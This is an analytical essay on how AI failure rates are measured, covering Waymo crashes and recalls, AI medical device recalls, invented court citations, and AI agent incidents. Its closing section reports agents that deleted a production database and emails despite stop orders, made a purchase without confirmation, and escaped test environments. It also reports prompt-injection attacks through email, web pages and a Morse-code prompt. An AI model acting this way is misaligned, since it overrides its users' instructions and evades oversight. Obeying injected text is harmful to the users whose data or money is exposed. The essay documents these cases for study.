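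The pace of crashes matters more than the running total, which can only go up. Waymo's cars added about 61 injury crashes between the two editions, half as many as in all the years before. Someone following the news would have seen robotaxi crashes become much more frequent. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week in October 2025, and Waymo (2026) reported more than 4 million by March 2026. At a constant 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that increase in driving would raise the number of injury crashes from 1.3 to 2.7 a week without changing the risk of any particular trip.

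The small fall in the rate is not good evidence that the cars improved. At the old rate, the additional miles would have produced about 71 crashes instead of 61, and a difference of 10 could easily be due to chance. The benchmark also fell, from 3.90 to 3.77, which suggests that Waymo's driving shifted toward slightly safer streets. Waymo's rate was 81.7% below the benchmark in December and 82.1% below it in June. The rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.29 per million miles.

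Over these months, Waymo's crash rate did not fall nearly as fast as use grew, so the third premise of the argument held for Waymo. It may hold for some time. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 cars. If each car drove as much as it does now, the rate would have to fall by 80%, to about 0.13, to keep the weekly number of injury crashes from rising.

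Total crashes can fall even as Waymo crashes rise, because Waymo's cars replace some human driving. At the benchmark rate, people driving the same 271.3 million miles would have had about 1,023 injury crashes, compared with Waymo's 182. Robotaxis also add some driving, such as empty trips between rides, which makes the reduction smaller. But by these figures, they would have to drive 5.6 miles for every human mile they replace to cancel it completely.

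### Five recalls in a year

A recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely, so nobody has to bring one in for repair. Because the cars share their software, a recall usually covers the whole driverless fleet. The number of vehicles recalled therefore depends on the size of the fleet rather than the severity of the defect. A recall in May 2025 covered 1,212 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), and the latest recalls cover 4,488.

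| Filed | What the cars did | Vehicles | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus was still stopped | 3,067 | Software update; NHTSA is reviewing whether it worked |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy not ready at filing |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update and operational changes |
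| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | In development at filing |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Update reportedly deployed |

#### School buses

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the school bus defect to a software update that most of the fleet received in mid-September 2025. Waymo had already programmed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could now treat a car waiting behind a school bus as an obstruction and make it drive on while the bus's red lights were flashing. The defect appeared only when the new prediction method was combined with the existing feature.

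Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a car in Georgia drove around a stopped bus and passed close to children getting off. Waymo updated its fleet between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Austin's school district had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that can't explain an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating along with similar ones. Waymo said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, and declined the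 district's request to stop driving near schools at drop-off and pick-up times.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether Waymo's software fix for school bus incidents had worked. According to the agency's notice, RQ26006, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Austin's schools documented 19 violations and Atlanta's documented six. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

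The fix may have worked even if most of the incidents came after it, because Waymo's cars drove far more miles after the fix than before it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, in which the cars would have driven roughly 18 million miles at their pace then. They drove around 100 million in the first half of 2026 alone. If, say, 60% of the incidents came after the fix, the rate per mile could still have fallen by more than 70%. Incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus would be a better measure than incidents per mile, but nobody has published a count of those encounters.

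A lower rate would still not be enough, because a recall remedy should remove the defect and the law requires drivers to stop for a school bus every time. NHTSA has yet to establish whether the later incidents had the same cause as the earlier ones. If they did, Waymo missed the remaining fault when it validated the update; otherwise, it fixed one fault but left another.

#### Floods and freeways

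The flood recall followed a single event on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists affected software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been present for four years before a car met conditions that exposed it. On the day of the event, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This makes the cars less likely to encounter floods, but it doesn't make them stop when they do.

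Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. It made its first fix for construction zones in April 2026, after its cars drove past ramp-closure signs in six cases in Phoenix, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of planned closures.

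On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars either failing to recognize the construction zone or putting too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo halted freeway driving again. It began releasing new software on June 16 and started to bring back freeway rides on June 25.

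By autumn, cars were entering closed lanes again. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counts at least eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, when Waymo issued another update, and says three more cars entered closed lanes a few days later. If those dates are right, the new update failed within days. But the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closure on US 101 on November 5. These may be the same three cars, in which case they entered before the update.

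California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. The department cited repeated entries into construction zones despite Waymo's corrections, and a car that tried to pass police officers slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101 and that no car had collided with anything. It also stopped its freeway rides in every other market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The California restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*).

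Waymo filed the two latest recalls on November 19. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy.

### What a crash rate leaves out

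Waymo's crash rate reflects none of this, because the known school bus and construction-zone cases behind the recalls involved no collisions. Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets, because its cars have not driven enough on freeways, so it would have left out even an injury in one of the freeway construction zones.

Even serious consequences might have been hard to see in Waymo's rate. Before July 2026, the public record included 25 school bus violations in Austin and Atlanta, one incident on a flooded road and 13 entries into construction zones. If all 39 events had injured somebody and counted toward the rate, it would have been 0.81 instead of 0.67, still 78% below the human benchmark.

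An average over all miles is a poor measure of how cars handle situations that make up a tiny share of those miles. A human driver who ignores one stopped school bus may well stop for the next, but when thousands of cars run the same software, a flaw in how they handle school buses can recur wherever a similar situation arises. The cars may then fail at a large share of the school buses they meet, even if such failures are rare per mile. Measuring this would require counting the school buses, floods and lane closures that the cars met, and how often they responded correctly. Waymo could probably do this from its own recordings, but it doesn't publish such counts. There is also no good human benchmark for these situations, because few people report that they drove past a line of cones.

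Recall counts have the opposite problem, because they pick out rare situations but don't account for miles driven. Five recalls in a year could mean that the cars are getting worse, that they are driving more miles in more kinds of places, or that Waymo and NHTSA are acting on smaller problems. The flood recall followed one event with an empty car, which suggests that the threshold for a recall is low.

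The freeway cases fit the argument that expanding into new uses brings new failures. The trouble with lane closures came within a year of Waymo opening freeway rides to the public, and three rounds of changes, in April, June and November, did not end it. On surface streets, Waymo expanded quickly and its crash rate did not rise. Growth seems to have caused problems only where the type of driving changed.

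### Tesla, other operators and driver assistance

Waymo is the only company whose record allows this kind of analysis. US rules require operators to report crashes, but not how many miles their cars drive or whether a person was supervising during those miles. IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

Its study found that between 2021 and 2024, Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi unit, was involved in 50 reportable crashes, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi unit, in 10. Zoox's crash rate can't be calculated from the crash reports without knowing how far its cars drove. The rate would have been about the same as Waymo's if they had driven 8 million miles, and about four times as high if they had driven 2 million.

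The same gap affects Tesla, which started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period that IIHS studied. At first, an employee rode in each car and could intervene. A useful crash rate would need separate mileage for rides with and without an employee, because the employee may prevent crashes that the software would have caused. For Waymo, IIHS left 25 of the 89 reportable crashes out of the driverless rate because they happened under human supervision.

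Driver-assistance systems, such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, are even harder to assess. They steer and control speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over, which people do badly when they have little else to do. To compare crash rates, a researcher would need to know how many miles were driven with the system on and how often human drivers crash on similar roads. Drivers tend to use these systems on freeways, where crashes per mile are lower, so a comparison with all human driving would make the systems look safer than they are. Drivers also take over when driving gets difficult, and if a crash follows a second later, someone has to decide whether to attribute it to the system or the driver.

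IIHS concludes that current federal data can't support continuous monitoring as driverless fleets expand. Requiring every operator to report its miles, split by road type and by whether a person was supervising, would fix much of this. Until then, the finding that robotaxis crash less than people do applies only to Waymo, on city streets without much snow.

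## Medical devices and court filings: failures are counted, uses are not

Researchers can calculate Waymo's crash rate because the company publishes how many miles its cars drive. Medicine and law have detailed records of what went wrong, but no comparable count of uses. Hospitals don't report how many patients they examine with AI-enabled devices, and courts don't know how many of the documents they receive came from a chatbot.

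### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorized. The September 4, 2026 update has 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs, an AI software firm, up 163 in about half a year from the 1,451 devices authorized through the end of 2025. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 253 authorizations in 2024, and only ten in the list's first decade, which began in 1995.

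These growth figures are approximate. The FDA searches its public device summaries for AI-related terms, and it warns that the resulting list is not comprehensive. If a device's summary comes out too late for one update, the agency adds the device in a later one (FDA, *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*), so some of the 163 may be older. Radiology accounts for most of the list, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. None of the devices used generative AI as of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

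The list counts products, not uses. One entry may read every chest X-ray at a large hospital chain, while hardly anyone has bought another.

The main study of how these products fail is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum. It covers 950 devices authorized through November 2024. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of them (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delay or loss of a function. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

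The 182 recalls may represent fewer than 182 faults, because the FDA can issue several recall numbers for one fault. The letter's main chart shows separate totals for recall numbers and for the issues behind them. A recall of an AI-enabled device can also concern a part unrelated to AI.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, partly because many of the devices are new. The FDA authorized roughly a quarter of the devices in 2024, and the study could include recalls of those devices only if they happened early. The letter also plots the share of devices still free of recalls over time, using a standard method that accounts for the shorter follow-up of newer products. That curve is a better guide than the 43% figure to how soon devices are recalled.

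Devices with no clinical validation, meaning no reported test on patients or patient data, were more likely to be recalled. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, who led the study, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. Most of the other devices probably hadn't either, so this alone is little evidence that a lack of trials makes recalls more likely. FDA Law Blog found that 96% of listed devices came through the 510(k) route, which usually requires no trial. The company instead shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

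The comparison between validated and unvalidated devices is more informative, but the difference has at least two possible explanations. Validation may catch faults before release, in which case companies could have found some of the recalled faults earlier. Or companies that validate their products may also build them more carefully. How widely a device is used complicates both explanations, since a popular device has more users to run into its faults and report them.

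Evidence on whether AI makes devices less reliable is thin. The JAMA Health Forum letter found that AI devices had about twice the baseline recall rate, a comparison that Tom's Hardware repeats from a Reuters report. But the baseline covers all devices authorized under similar rules, from surgical gloves to infusion pumps, and a program that measures tumors can fail in more ways than a glove. A fair test would compare AI software with conventional software that does the same task, is the same age and gets the same amount of use.

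The failure rate of AI-enabled devices is therefore unknown, as is whether it is rising or falling. Healthcare Brew cites a 2025 review, which found that AI programs with strong clinical data before release "frequently" do worse in varied real hospitals. This is the distribution shift that Arnold and Toner warned of. It suggests that failure rates in use are higher than the tests imply, but not whether they are changing. To measure the trend, researchers would need yearly counts of the patients on whom hospitals used each device.

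### Injury reports and the TruDi lawsuits

The FDA also collects reports of individual injuries and malfunctions. Manufacturers must report when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and doctors and patients can report too. These reports are useful as early warnings. If several surgeons independently report the same frozen screen, the agency has good reason to investigate.

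These reports are much weaker evidence of cause. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* notes that they may be incomplete and are not meant to determine why something went wrong. The person filing a report may not know whether the AI feature was on or what the screen showed when the injury happened. The same injury might also have happened with an older device, since sinus surgery takes place close to the brain and major arteries.

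Surgeons use the TruDi Navigation System in operations for chronic sinusitis to track their instruments inside the patient's head. The FDA received eight reports of problems with TruDi before its maker added AI and at least 100 afterward, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of the Reuters investigation.

One report describes a surgeon who mistakenly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two others concern patients who allegedly had strokes after an injury to a major artery, and both patients sued in Texas. In the first case, which the AI Incident Database dates to June 2022, Erin Ralph had a stroke after surgery, and doctors removed part of her skull to relieve brain swelling. In the second, Donna Fernihough had a stroke in May 2023 when her carotid artery was damaged during the operation. Her lawsuit claims that the companies knew the AI could be inconsistent and unreliable. According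 to one of the two suits, TruDi was "arguably safer" before the AI was added.

The companies dispute the allegations. Acclarent, which sold TruDi, said it had distributed the system but not designed or manufactured it, according to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026). Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent from Johnson & Johnson in 2024, said there was no evidence linking the AI to any injury. Reuters could not independently verify the allegations.

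FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that Acclarent began recalling one version of the software in September 2023, for use with a curette, a scraping instrument. The record lists Acclarent under "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer", a heading that covers either role, so it doesn't show who made the system. The recall also doesn't establish what happened in any particular operation. No public evidence yet shows that TruDi's AI caused either stroke.

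The rise from eight reports to 100, a factor of 12.5, doesn't establish whether problems became more frequent per operation either. If surgeons performed 12.5 times as many operations with TruDi after the change as before, and reported problems just as readily, the rate per operation stayed the same. If they performed twice as many, the rate rose about sixfold. Acclarent or its owner could probably estimate the number of operations from sales and service records. Separate figures for operations with the AI feature on and off would be better still, because they would allow a comparison within the same product and years.

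The FDA may be less able to investigate than it was. According to Tom's Hardware, 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the division that studies imaging and software reliability have left or lost their jobs.

### How a language model invents a court case

In law, the cause of a failure is usually much clearer, because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. Court citations follow a strict pattern of party names, volume number, abbreviated law report series, page and year, so a model that has seen many of them can write one that looks correct but matches no real case. Unless the model has a search tool, it does not look the case up.

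A language model usually gets landmark cases right because they appear often in its training text. The relevant case on an obscure point may appear there once or not at all, so the most likely text is a blend of pieces from other cases. Invented quotations arise in much the same way, when the model expresses the gist of an opinion in words that a judge might have written.

The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* suggests that models are more likely to give a wrong answer than to respond that they have no suitable case. It also observes that the invented cases often support the user's argument. That makes sense, since a lawyer who asks for a case supporting a particular argument has already described the ideal case, and the model only has to fill in the details. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) predicts that people without lawyers will have more trouble, because their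 questions may contain a legal misconception that the model then builds on.

Search tools reduce the problem by giving the model real cases, but they don't remove it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the errors in real filings into five types. Some citations lead to no case. Others give a real reference under the wrong name, such as a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" whose volume and page belong to a case about the National Gypsum company. The other three types can occur even when the model has found the right case. They are a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a legal point that the case doesn't support.

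### More than 2,300 court decisions

In the best-known early example, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) traces the growth in such cases since then through a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in April 2025. The database had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It had 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

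The database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. An accusation from the other side is generally not enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions. The database doesn't attempt to cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court.

Most of the people involved are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the database in October, when it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the U.S. cases and lawyers for 587. Many entries record only a warning, but 116 of the lawyer entries record a professional sanction.

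Some of the lawyers work for prominent firms. On April 9, 2026, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. The motion had several inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, and the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, raised the errors, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Nine days later, the co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group apologized to the judge in a letter described in Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm admitted its standard review had missed the errors.

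In a second case, which came to light in November 2026, a senior prosecutor for Britain's Crown Prosecution Service cited a nonexistent precedent. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Cases like this make AI use even harder to measure, because a lawyer who only ran a search may not think of it as using AI.

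Closer attention probably explains some of the database's growth, but eDiscovery Today makes a good argument that it can't explain all of it. If people were only getting better at finding cases, they should also have found many from earlier years, yet they found few. Among US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill counts 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October 10. A separate search of Canadian decisions, described in Law360 Canada, found 7 involving nonexistent cases in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. The argument is limited because a later search can find only the fake cases that a court noticed at the time, and judges were probably less suspicious in 2024.

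The number of cases seems to have started falling in 2026. Robert gives Charlotin's count as 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He doesn't consider invented citations a major problem, saying "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

The decline may be partly due to cases being entered late. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database had only 690 cases in mid-December 2025. Decisions from the last two weeks of that month can't account for all 254 additional cases, so well over 100 older cases must have been added after mid-December. The third quarter would need only 23% more cases to match the first. Late additions on the scale of those for 2025 could close most or all of that gap,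 although the first-quarter count may also still grow.

Courts also take time to rule, so a decision in July may concern a brief written in March with a model that its developer has since replaced. Even if fake cases become less common, errors overall may not. Robert links to a Texas Lawyer article whose headline suggests that subtler errors may be replacing fake cases, and judges are less likely to notice those.

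### Why measured error rates run from 1% to 88%

Tests of the models themselves have a known denominator, so they do give rates. Those rates differ enormously because the tests measure different things.

Liu and colleagues asked eight versions of ChatGPT, each the default free model in its time, to draft legal documents like the ones that had got people into trouble. They gave each version the same 92 prompts and checked the resulting citations, more than 8,000 in all, against legal databases. They counted a citation as invented if it led to no real case or to a case with a different name. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. That increase is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

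Other tests count more kinds of error. The best-known study of commercial legal research tools, by Magesh and colleagues in 2025, found that they hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they search a legal database before answering, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The researchers asked the tools legal research questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, even if the tool had invented nothing.

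The highest figures come from questions about particular cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues in which error rates on questions about federal cases ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, an older model from Meta. For one type of question, the researchers gave a model the reference and year of a case and asked for the main holding. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of those answers against a legal database and could confirm 42 as correct.

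| Test | Task | What counts as a failure | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dahl and colleagues, 2024 | Answer questions about given federal cases | A wrong answer | 58% to 88% |
| Magesh and colleagues, 2025 | Answer legal research questions with a search tool | Wrong law, or a source that doesn't support the answer | 17% to 33% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Draft a document and choose the citations | A citation to no real case, or under the wrong name | 1.2% to about 25% |

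Much of the gap between the top and bottom rows comes from who chooses the cases. A model drafting a brief can cite cases it can recall reliably, but a model answering test questions has to use the cases researchers picked. GPT-3.5 benefited from being able to choose, as it mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 citations each in other documents. GPT-4o cited more obscure cases and still made fewer mistakes. The models also differ in age, so the table can't show which tasks are hardest for a current model.

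The choice of denominator can matter even more. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other ten, so it fails on 10% of all questions. Some benchmarks instead divide the wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, to measure how often it gives a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer. On that measure, its hallucination rate is 100%. A second model that also gets 90 right but declines to answer eight of the other ten would score 2% on the first measure and 20% on the second. Two models that answer the same number of questions correctly can therefore have reported rates of 2% and over 90%.

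Tests that ask a model to summarize a supplied document also tend to give low error rates, because the model can take its facts from the document. These numbers aren't wrong, but a test of drafting is more useful to a lawyer who wants to know how often a draft will contain an invented case.

The failure rate also depends on whether it is measured per citation or per document. If each citation has a 6.57% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a brief with ten citations has about a 49% chance of containing at least one invented citation. At 1.23% per citation, that chance is about 12%. Liu and colleagues found that newer models also put more citations in each document, so the risk per document can rise even if the risk per citation stays the same.

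The results in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* don't contradict Charlotin's view that better models explain the decline in 2026. The newest of the eight models tested dates from late 2025, and all eight came from the free tier, as the paper stresses. The paper also describes invented citations in filings as steadily growing, but its chart shows a cumulative total, which can't go down.

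### Whether the rate in court is rising

Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* comes closest to measuring AI use in court. Researchers looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. They found almost none in 2022, but found them in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California. They calibrated their detectors with filings from Charlotin's database, in which invented cases had revealed the use of AI.

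This estimate is uncertain, because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints, depending on its settings. Complaints also usually cite few cases, and AI use may have grown at a different rate in briefs and motions, where citations matter most. Surveys can't replace the estimate. Hicks cites one in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier, but it counts someone who uses AI once a month the same as someone who uses it all day.

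Without a count of uses, the database can't show which tools are safest. Vaquill found that 57 of the US entries involving lawyers name ChatGPT or another GPT model and 14 name Claude. GPT models could appear about four times as often simply because about four times as many lawyers use them. Most entries don't identify the tool.

The number of US decisions involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025. Unless lawyers' use of AI grew as much, either AI-assisted filings contained fakes more often or courts caught a larger share of them. If the 19% fall between the first and third quarters of 2026 holds after late entries are added, and if AI use kept growing, then detected fakes per AI-assisted filing fell by more than 19%. The failure rate would then have fallen faster than use grew, contrary to the third premise of the argument. It's too early to be confident of this.

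The tests also suggest far more fake citations than the court record shows. If people filed 100,000 AI-drafted briefs a year, with ten citations each, and checked none of the citations, about 49,000 briefs would contain a fake at GPT-5.1's rate. Charlotin's worldwide database has 1,390 decisions from 2026. People may catch most of the fakes before filing, use better tools than the free ones, or ask AI only to polish their prose. Courts may also miss a great many fakes. Some of these explanations are much more worrying than others, but the database can't show which are correct.

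A study of scientific papers shows how to get the missing figure. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found that nonexistent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with at least 146,932 in 2025 alone. Since the 111 million references cover more than one year, the share of nonexistent references in 2025 must have been above 0.13%. That share includes references in papers written without AI, so it isn't a failure rate for the models. But it doesn't depend on editors noticing the errors, and journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

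Courts could do the same by drawing a random sample of filings each quarter and checking every citation. This would show whether invented cases are becoming more common per filing. If courts could also reliably estimate how many of the sampled filings were drafted with AI, they could calculate a rate per AI-assisted filing. Software could do some of the checking. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a GPT-5 agent with access to legal databases caught every nonexistent case but also raised many false alarms, so a person would have to confirm what it flagged.

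## AI agents: why a capable system can still be unreliable

An AI agent is a model that takes actions through tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. It can therefore do damage directly, whereas an invented court case does none until a person files it. The model receives a goal and chooses an action. The software around it carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. This loop may repeat hundreds of times before anyone looks at the outcome.

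### Failures in ordinary use

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything (Kumar, HN and colleagues, *The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026). The user had given the agent a coding task, and it could issue several consequential commands without approval for each one. The ban on changes was only an instruction to the model, and the agent's permissions evidently still allowed it to delete the data.

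In February 2026, an agent built with a program called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete Summer Yue's emails despite commands to stop. Atherton identifies Yue as director of AI alignment at Meta, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, so inexperience with AI is unlikely to explain the incident.

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without its user's required confirmation, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, an agent with remote access to a user's computer changed the system in a way that left the machine unusable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites this as an example of how much an agent's tools affect what can go wrong.

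None of those failures required an attacker, but others did. In May 2026, a user of the social network X reportedly got a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in crypto tokens by sending it a prompt in Morse code. Later that month, Meta's AI support bot reportedly let people take over high-profile Instagram accounts. Both cases combine misuse with malfunction, and they show why permissions matter, since a chatbot without the ability to transfer funds could only have written a bad reply to the Morse code message.

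It is usually hard to tell from outside why an agent failed. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent perceives a situation, understands it, decides or acts. One failure can involve all three. If an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger, the malicious page is a contextual factor, weak filtering of inputs is a system factor, and the agent's decision to follow the instructions is a cognitive error.

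An agent that keeps running after being told to stop may have misunderstood the order, or it may never have received it. These failures would look the same in a headline but need different repairs. To tell such causes apart, investigators would need the agent's activity log and ideally its written reasoning. Public incident databases rarely have either, because such records can contain private information.

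Developers have also disclosed that during tests, agents left the environments meant to contain them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior in one hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

### What the Agent Incident Registry can show

Kumar and colleagues built their registry to record agent failures in more detail than general incident databases do. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records, research papers and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026.

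Many of these events harmed nobody. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. No customer is known to have lost data that way, so the registry lists the event as a demonstrated weakness, while the Replit deletion is listed as realized harm.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realized harm |
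| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that someone found and disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| **Total** | **487** | **184** |

In 336 of the registry's 487 records, a generative AI system itself took the action. Others concern robots and vehicles, attacks on an AI system, or people who acted on a chatbot's answer. Of the 336, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. The registry classifies 44 of these 81 as attacks, 34 (about 42%) as failures with no attacker, and three as cases that began as disclosures or demonstrations.

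The 24% is the share of registry records with realized harm, not the chance that an agent's failure will cause harm, let alone the chance that using an agent will. Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry cannot give failure rates, because it samples public disclosures rather than agents in use. Its contents depend heavily on who publishes. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. Leaving that site out raises the harmful share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share would fall even if agents were doing more damage.

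The same problem affects what looks like the registry's most important result. Harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants, which act mainly in response to a user, but in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. These figures don't show that autonomy is dangerous, because the two groups contain different kinds of records. Attacks and failures in real use, which nearly always involve harm, account for 33 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents but only 7 of the 83 about assistants. Most of the assistant records are weaknesses that researchers reported before anyone exploited them. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalog for this difference, the harmful shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. The adjusted figures don't show that autonomy is safe either, because nobody knows how much people used each kind of agent.

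Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check does not show how often two people would agree independently. The registry is most useful as a list of things to test. One well-known set of 1,054 security tests for agents contains only attacks, so an agent could pass all of them and still delete a database unprompted.

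### How errors multiply over a long task

Measuring how often agents fail requires running them on known tasks and counting the failures. The simplest model assumes that a task consists of steps, that one wrong step ruins the task, and that success on one step doesn't affect the chance of success on another. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. Under this model, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

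| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

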